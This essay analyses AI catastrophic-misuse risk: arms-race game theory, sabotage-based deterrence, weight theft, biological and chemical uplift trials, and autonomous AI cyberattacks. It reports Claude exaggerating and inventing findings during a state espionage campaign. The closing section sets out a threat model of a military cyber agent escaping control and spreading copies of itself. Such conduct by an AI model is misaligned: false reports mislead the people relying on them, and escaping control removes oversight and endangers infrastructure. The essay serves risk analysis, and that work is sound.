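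The formula can't establish that small groups are becoming more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that they are in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people had warned that guns, germs, poison and hacking were letting smaller groups do more damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried that focusing on extreme and unlikely scenarios would lead to bad policy.

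Hanson's objection is strong against the higher numbers. No small group has ever killed millions of people, and if the yearly chance had been 63%, even five years in a row without such an event would have had a probability below 1%. The objection is much weaker against a risk of 1% a year, which would still leave about a 60% chance of no event in 50 years. Past data also provide little evidence about a technology that could change *N* quickly.

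States differ from individuals because there are so few of them. Nine have nuclear weapons. With *N* = 9 and *p* at one in a million, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about one in 110,000. For that chance to reach 1%, each state's *p* would have to be roughly one in 900. Bostrom points out that one reckless actor in a million is not alarming when only a handful have the capability, so people with unusual motives don't explain a figure that high. The danger from states arises when ordinary leaders have reasons to do something terrible.

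### An arms race between two states

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to deploy an AI weapon that both would prefer nobody to have. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by deploying. Whatever B does, A does better by deploying, and the same is true for B. Both therefore deploy and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

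This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side is aggressive or mistaken. It depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. A promise to hold back wouldn't help by itself, because each state does best by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same payoffs to set out a view they reject, that states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.

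The weapon may also endanger the state that deploys it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rational leader might deploy an AI weapon that they believe has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, if they believe they would otherwise have a 99% chance of losing a war. Assuming the weapon removes any chance of defeat, deploying it looks better to a leader who thinks extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). If the enemy deploys a weapon with the same risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance of extinction rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²), and people in neutral countries face it too.

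Leaders have accepted dangers of this size before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

### Can states avoid the race?

Real states face each other year after year, so they can punish a rival that breaks an understanding not to deploy. Under the payoffs above, a state that deploys first gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year. If its rival then deploys for good, it gets 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Breaking the understanding benefits the state only if it values each year less than half as much as the year before. This result is fairly hopeful, but it depends on each side being able to see what the other has deployed, which is harder with software than with missile silos. It also fails if the weapon would let its owner dominate everyone else, because rivals could not punish the owner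 afterwards.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would get this kind of dominance. AI that is far ahead of everyone else's might give a state control over its rivals, but AI that is one step ahead might not, and a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal the model or attack the data centre. They therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They also reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because they think a race makes catastrophes more likely. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The dangers in their example include preventive war and loss of control over AI.

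| | B doesn't race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't race** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, since a state now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Under these payoffs, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race, so the table doesn't fully support their argument.

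A small change to the payoffs would rescue the argument. If racing alone is worth 2, because even the winner has to live with the danger it created, then holding back is better against a rival that also holds back. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one half. States then need enough trust in each other to hold back, and treaties and inspections can help with that. The argument therefore depends on whether winning the race leaves a state worse off than if nobody had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum clearly think it could, and their section on the dangers supports this better than their numbers do.

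They also argue that *q* isn't fixed. A government that races convinces its rivals that they have to race too, so believing that a race is inevitable can help cause one. In 2025 they didn't think that the United States and China were in a race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many advanced models had openly available weights. Each of those conditions can change.

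*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using threats to change the payoffs of a race between states. Under its form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Racing alone would then bring a ruined project instead of dominance, and a state that feared losing could sabotage its rival without joining the race.

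Deterrence has made rivals safer before. Bostrom notes that nuclear strategists commonly believe the Cold War became more stable once both superpowers had gained a reasonably secure ability to retaliate, by the mid-1960s. Until then, American war plans had leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves further study but see several ways it could fail. It would probably only slow AI down, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on one large data centre. If AI projects became good at resisting sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its enemy was training a dangerous model there. Deterrence also works only on governments that know about the threat and believe their rivals would carry it out.

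MAIM is also meant to deter states from building superintelligence, so it wouldn't obviously stop an army from deploying ordinary autonomous drones. Those drones don't threaten anyone with permanent domination and aren't worth a war to prevent. And a state that intends to hold back can still have an accident. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues, wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

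### Hackers, armed groups and insiders

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend deterrence to restrain states' intent and nonproliferation to limit rogue actors' capabilities. Some actors fit neither category.

State-sponsored hackers have a government's money and protection, but the government can deny any connection with them. The threat of retaliation deters the government only if the victim can identify it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will help attackers hide their identity, which would weaken deterrence and might lead a victim to retaliate against the wrong country. State-sponsored hackers sometimes use a company's model rather than a government's own, as the group behind the GTG-1002 campaign did with Claude. A company's account checks can therefore sometimes hinder a state, at least until the state has a good enough model of its own.

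Armed groups vary more in how they respond to threats. One that governs territory has something to lose, so threats may work on it. Threats are unlikely to work on a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and injured 5,800. Bostrom says both Aum and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

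In the many-actors formula, a group like this counts as one actor with a high *p*. A dozen groups, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, would be as dangerous as 12,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance, but the groups would be much easier for an intelligence service to watch.

An insider has an institution's access but no authority to use it for an attack. This could be an engineer at an AI company who can run a model without its safeguards, or an officer who controls a fleet of drones. Neither needs much money, and both are already inside most of the defences. But insiders are few and their employers know who they are, so vetting them is more promising than vetting the general public. Bostrom makes a similar point about new biological techniques. Perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could use them for the first few years, and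 screening job applicants more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk.

### Stolen and released weights

Stealing a model's weights can free an actor from depending on the developer for access. Anyone with a copy can run the model without an account, so the developer can't cut them off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels. At the highest, a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, people generally placed AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would be difficult, and quick fixes over a few months were very unlikely to be enough.

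Anyone who steals a model still needs enough computing power to run it and enough skill to use it. States have both, so they are the most likely to steal a model and the most likely to benefit from it. Competitors can sometimes partly catch up with a developer without stealing anything, by *distilling* its model, which means training their own on the answers it gives to ordinary customers.

The effect of model theft on an arms race is ambiguous. If rivals can always steal the leading model, no state can get far enough ahead to dominate the others, so states have less reason to race. They also have less reason to be careful, because a government that slows down to test its model has no assurance that a rival with a stolen copy will do the same.

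The theft plainly increases the risk of misuse by individuals if the thief publishes the weights or loses control of them. *N* would then rise from the number of people with access to the thief's computers to the number with suitable hardware. They would all gain access at once, and later improvements to the developer's safeguards would not apply to the copies.

A developer can produce the same result with good intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that openly releases an AI system with biological skills because it expects the system to save lives. Even if every other team thinks the release too dangerous, the least cautious team decides for everybody. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of misjudging such a release, the many-actors formula gives about a 40% chance that at least one would do so, and the others could not recall the files.

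## Chemical and biological weapons

The danger of releasing an AI system with biological skills depends on how much it could help someone build a working weapon. AI makes beginners much better at answering difficult biology questions, but a large laboratory trial using mid-2025 models found no clear improvement in what beginners could make. Most of the evidence on 2026 models comes from the companies that built them.

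### From intent to mass casualties

An attacker who wants to kill many people with a chemical or biological weapon has to complete four broad stages. Planning means choosing a weapon and a target and working out what the project will need. Acquisition means getting materials and equipment without alarming suppliers or the police. Production means making enough of the agent of good enough quality without poisoning or infecting the people who make it. Delivery means bringing it to the victims in a form that can still harm them.

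Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each *p* is the chance of completing a stage after completing the ones before it. Suppose a group has an even chance of planning well and a one-in-ten chance at each of the three later stages, which gives it an overall chance of one in 2,000. An AI system that made the planning perfect would double this to one in 1,000. A system that instead doubled the group's chances at each later stage would raise it eightfold, to one in 250. These numbers are invented, and a real group can try again after a failure, but the example suggests that help with planning alone has a limited effect.

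Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots, can most obviously help with planning, since it consists largely of reading, comparing and writing. They can also answer questions during the later stages, such as why an experiment failed, but somebody still has to do the experiment. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to put into words and which people learn by practising and by watching someone skilled. Someone without it can follow written instructions exactly and still fail.

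Organising a project that needs several specialists is also an obstacle. Someone has to find them, pay them and keep them working together in secret, perhaps for years, and any of them might go to the police. AI could reduce this obstacle, because a plotter who can ask a model questions needs fewer collaborators.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had advantages that few private groups have had. It had thousands of followers, a great deal of money, university-trained scientists and its own laboratories, and the Japanese police were slow to interfere with a registered religion. It tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It built a plant to produce a chemical weapon by the tonne but never got it working as intended, and the poison its members released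 on the subway came from a small batch made in a hurry.

Aum's failures were partly organisational, because its leaders valued devotion over competence and pursued several ambitious projects at once. A better-run group with the same resources might have killed many more people, so the case is fairly weak evidence that mass killing is beyond private groups.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes disguised as civilian research centres. It had its own test sites, and the Soviet armed forces already had missiles and aircraft. In 1979 a leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president acknowledged the military's responsibility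 only in 1992.

A private group would probably not have survived such an accident, but the Soviet programme continued for another decade. A state can buy what it needs on its own authority, have experienced staff train new staff, test its products and pay for years of failure. In the formula, these advantages raise all four probabilities and allow many attempts.

An expert can also act alone. The 2001 letter attacks in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others, and investigators concluded that the attacker had specialist knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment, as Chin recounts. The worry is that AI might help people without that background carry out a similar attack.

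### Designing molecules on a computer

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes one of the best-known pieces of evidence on AI and chemical weapons. The researchers worked with a small American company whose software is designed to find new medicines and normally avoids toxic compounds. For a conference on how new technology might affect arms control, they set the software to search for toxic compounds instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more poisonous.

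The researchers didn't make any of the new molecules, and the software's predictions of toxicity may be wrong. The search also didn't show that anyone could produce these compounds in quantity, store them or deliver them. The experiment covered part of the planning stage, and experts carried it out with software they knew well. Aum didn't need new poisons such as these, since the known ones are deadly enough. The experiment did show how little effort experts needed to reverse a protective feature of their software.

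Biological design tools are AI models that specialise in biological data, such as protein sequences, and help scientists design new proteins. Chin wrote in 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that an AI model had suggested a new route to a biological weapon. Researchers disagreed about whether LLMs alone added much to the danger, but Chin thought that LLMs combined with biological design tools posed a clearer risk.

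General-purpose models have since started to do some of the specialised tools' work themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model it released to vetted partners in June, describes two tests with unpublished data from a gene-therapy company. In the first, Mythos 5 used only its general knowledge to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and did better than a basic application of a specialised protein model. In the second, it predicted the properties of genetic sequences more accurately than 90% of the 57 human participants, who came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic treats these skills as an early warning and considers them necessary, but far from sufficient, for designing a dangerous organism.

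### Measuring uplift

Neither the toxic-molecule search nor these prediction tests measured uplift. To measure it, researchers give two similar groups the same well-defined task, let only one use AI, and compare how many succeed. They need the control group because some people would succeed without AI.

Researchers can report AI's effect on the success rate as a ratio or as a difference. If AI raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the rate has doubled, but only one more person in a hundred succeeds. If AI raises it from 40% to 80%, the ratio is the same, but 40 more people in a hundred succeed. If there are very many potential attackers, even the smaller difference could matter.

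The choice of control group affects the answer too. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to compare a model with an appropriate base case to tell minimal increases in risk from substantial ones. Internet search is a common base case. A developer could instead compare each new model with the one before, but that can hide a cumulative increase. If each of four successive models raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4, no single increase looks alarming, but together they nearly quadruple the original rate.

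Few companies had published trials of this sort by the summer of 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other AI companies it covered. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Written plans are easy to test, but a grader can only guess whether the author could have carried one out. With groups this small, a few unusually able people can also change the result.

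### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

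The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to work out which supplies to ask for. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

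Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the result by how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, since one more success in the LLM group would have made the rates nearly equal.

The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. That covers anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage, although the estimated probability of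 at least some benefit was 85.5%. Since the researchers chose this analysis after the fact, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

The same model gave a factor of 1.32 for the whole core sequence. The simple formula for the four stages would multiply an advantage of 1.4 at each of three tasks into a factor of about 2.7. The advantages don't seem to have multiplied this way, but it is hard to be sure with only nine completions in the whole trial.

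LLMs may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish. Given the rates they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The choice of beginners also limits what the trial can show about attackers. Beginners can't easily spot a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. A serious attacker might be a trained biologist, who would presumably get more out of the same models.

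The models also dated from summer 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because developers may connect future models to tools that automate laboratory work. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the participants were given a laboratory and supplies, did not need to work in secret, and had nothing to deliver at the end.

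### Better answers than experiments

In a second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on work they could do at a computer, such as answering hard questions about viruses and writing analysis code. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This result is very different from the laboratory trial's, but newer AI doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used models from the first half of 2025.

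Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. An LLM can answer a question almost directly, but a person doing an experiment has to turn that answer into weeks of careful manual work. Raising a score on a set of questions is also much easier than finishing a long project.

Beginners with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores to compare. The comparison favoured the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More worryingly, the LLMs often scored higher on their own than the beginners did with their help, so people could improve by learning to use the models better, even if the models did not improve. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information out of the models despite their safeguards.

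### What Anthropic reports about its 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' with a model from 2026. The most detailed public evidence comes from developers, and the fullest is Anthropic's on Mythos 5. The company treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed.

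Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with a skilled LLM user, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

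The exercise had a very small sample of six teams and no control group, because every team had the model. It suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but the graders guessed how much time the model saved rather than measuring it. Anthropic did use a control group in a trial on new chemical agents, in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did better, but one unusual person among the three could have shifted the comparison.

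However, Anthropic found that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. It tended to go along with a user's plan even when it had noticed flaws. A model like that would not have corrected the mistakes of Aum's leaders. When five teams with mixed skills used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic did not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether any of them would work.

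The company has since reached the same conclusions about two further models. In September it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and was no better on several of the weaknesses that had counted against it. Opus 5.5 is a product for general use, so preventing its misuse now depends heavily on its safeguards.

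When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, its safety filters diverted a wide range of biology questions to a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August because they were catching too much harmless work, but continued to block dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology.

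Anthropic reached all these verdicts itself. It has a reason to find the risk low, because it can't sell a model that it judges too dangerous to release, but it also benefits when its models look powerful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so verdicts from different months may not use the same standard.

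Outsiders have some part in the process. Deloitte's specialists tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists the outside evaluators Frontier Design and METR among those who tested that model before release. But testing a model at the developer's invitation is different from deciding whether it is safe. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants, develop new ones with third parties and let outsiders assess the risk independently. These requests seem reasonable, given how much the company has inferred from a handful of small teams.

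### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Aum had trained chemists and still failed to kill on the scale it wanted, and beginners with AI finished the laboratory tasks no more often than beginners without it. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and the group with AI got further at almost every step. People who reach the later steps may eventually finish if they have more time, and an attacker can keep working until they run out of money or are discovered.

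Sceptics also argue that high test scores have repeatedly failed to turn into practical results. Anthropic accepts this and gives it as one reason for discounting Mythos 5's scores. In a companion survey to the laboratory trial, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to finish, but far fewer did in both groups. But the forecasters also expected one task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, and it turned out to be much easier than they predicted, even without AI. Experts evidently don't know very well which skills are hard to acquire, so tacit knowledge may protect the public less than they assume.

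The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a "mirage" view, on which AI is overhyped and the real dangers include fraud, wasted money and distracted policymakers. The report takes this view seriously as a check on claims about particular uses, but most of its analysis assumes that AI is at least a powerful dual-use technology. It also argues that waiting for definitive evidence is itself risky. The laboratory trial illustrates the problem. It ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, when the models it used were already dated. Repeating the trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as beginners, would do more to settle the argument than another set of exam questions.

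In Anthropic's chemical trials, users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5, and the company expects that the model could speed up a well-funded expert team working on a new biological weapon. If that is right, the largest gains may go to a government laboratory that already employs experts, or to a small group of trained scientists that lacks one specialist, rather than to a lone beginner.

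There is very little public evidence about state programmes. The US State Department has for several years assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which both countries deny, but no public measurement exists of what AI adds to either programme. A government that tested how much AI helps its own weapons scientists would be unlikely to publish the results.

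A state might also be able to use the best models without a company's permission. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority.

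## Cyber weapons

Chemical and biological attackers have to make something physical, and AI has so far helped beginners least with that step. A cyberattack is mostly software, so an AI agent can carry one out as well as give advice about it. Agents already do much of this work in tests and, since 2025, in real break-ins. There is much less evidence that a cyberattack could kill large numbers of people.

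### From intrusion to damage

An intruder looks for a weakness in an organisation's computers, uses it to get in, and extends their access until they reach something worth stealing or breaking. Locking or erasing a company's files stops its business and costs it money. Physical damage usually requires access to *operational technology*, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Operators often keep these computers separate from the office network, and an intruder has to understand the equipment as well as the software to misuse them.

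A cyberattack can also stop a service without reaching the systems that control it. In 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) found AI tools that could help with each of the seven stages in a standard model of cyberattacks. They judged the tools weakest at the last stage, when the attacker decides what to do with the access and then does it, causing the damage.

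### Simulated attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests how far an AI agent can get through a cyberattack by itself. Its simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from a first look at a small corporate network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

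In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour would occur nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on operational technology. The earlier version had never completed it because it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial ones.

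Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of completing each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and about a 98% chance to finish 60%.

The test conditions were easier than those of most real attacks. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview can plan and carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network, but not that it could stay hidden from a security team. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step and throwing the intruder out, only about 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, and a 60%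 success rate would fall to about 12%.

However, many real organisations have nobody watching their networks, so a test without defenders is realistic for them. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

AISI has since built harder simulations. In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported results from one called "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security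 team, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI's results are now hard to dismiss on the grounds that its networks are too easy to break into, but it remains unclear whether the models could succeed against active defenders.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level, making it the first model OpenAI had placed there. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

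OpenAI's experts used Astra to look for flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on some of the test material, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two further flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers.

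*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that the security firm Irregular worked on with OpenAI, is slightly more reserved. It reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For one of Astra's successful browser attacks, Irregular had switched off an important protection that the model got past in OpenAI's own assessment, so the two firms' tests may have differed in difficulty. Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at evasion (52% against 51%), the skill it would need most against active defenders.

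The designation required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards must catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve, and attackers can keep trying. OpenAI itself judged that Astra was this capable and that the safeguards were good enough. AISI's later result supports the judgment about capability, but the safeguards were off during that test, so it did not assess them.

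### GTG-1002 and later attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that an espionage group it calls GTG-1002 had used its commercial model Claude in real attacks, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* summarises the agents' work, which included mapping targets, exploiting weaknesses, moving through networks and analysing what they found. Anthropic reported that the group targeted about 30 organisations and breached a small number of them, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work and people stepping in for a few important decisions.

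Security researchers soon raised doubts because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Without those traces, outsiders couldn't check the attribution or the percentage. Some also questioned how new the operation was, since hackers have automated much of their work for years. Anthropic admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to tell the story, because it recommends Claude to defenders.

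These doubts are mostly about how independently the model worked. The case is better evidence for the narrower claim that a state-linked group found a company's model worth using, even though the company could watch the group's activity and close its accounts.

Evidence from autumn 2026 depends less on one company. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that found flaws and attacked websites with no human involved at any stage. Google, as quoted in the article, claims this only for finding and exploiting the flaws. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) likewise refers to "several stages of an attack". The apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education sites, rather than critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

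Swiss officials confirmed five attacks by AI agents in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure operators, but nobody reported a major disruption. The FBI warned the same month that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network security, in attacks. In some cases they went from choosing a target to having high-level access in under three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026).

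Officials think AI tools have changed how often attackers can act more than what they can do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which has responded to numerous incidents, found that the tools add speed and scale but use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The UK's NCSC agrees that they give a typical attacker no new capability, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

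AI does not explain the whole rise in cybercrime. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025, and roughly 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Its head of research said that none of the incidents his team had analysed was fully automated, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a summary of a Financial Times analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

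### Self-spreading military agents

Dubber and Lazar think the greatest danger will come from armed forces. They argue that states will build autonomous agents to attack critical infrastructure, and that one of these could escape control, spread copies of itself across the internet and cause a catastrophe. The agent would not need to be superintelligent. Unlike a malfunctioning drone, which soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, it could keep operating.

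Dubber and Lazar's argument depends on four premises, the first of which is that such an agent is technically possible. In 2025 they acknowledged that there was no public evidence of anyone having deployed one, but they thought the remaining work was mainly to join existing tools together. One objection is that AI agents break down in unfamiliar situations. Dubber and Lazar reply that computers exchange data in standard formats, which are easier to interpret than a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two small self-spreading programs that could not adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. AISI's later results make the premise considerably more plausible. Even so, a runaway agent would have to keep working for weeks while people tried to remove it, and no published test comes close to that.

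The next premise is that states have reasons to build these agents and to deploy them before they are ready. A state could use them to coerce another government by threatening its country's electricity or water. It could also use them as a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect this to appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons.

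The dead hand seems a doubtful reason to build such a weapon. It deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it would work, and proving that could mean revealing the flaws it relies on, which the enemy would then fix. Dubber and Lazar make much the same point when they explain why inspectors couldn't verify a ban. Coercion is a better reason, given that a Russian military unit has already cut off electricity in Ukraine. But a state that wants to threaten one country doesn't obviously need a weapon that spreads by itself. NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread far beyond Ukraine and hit companies in Russia too. This suggests that a state might release something it can't control, though it also gives other states reason to be more careful.

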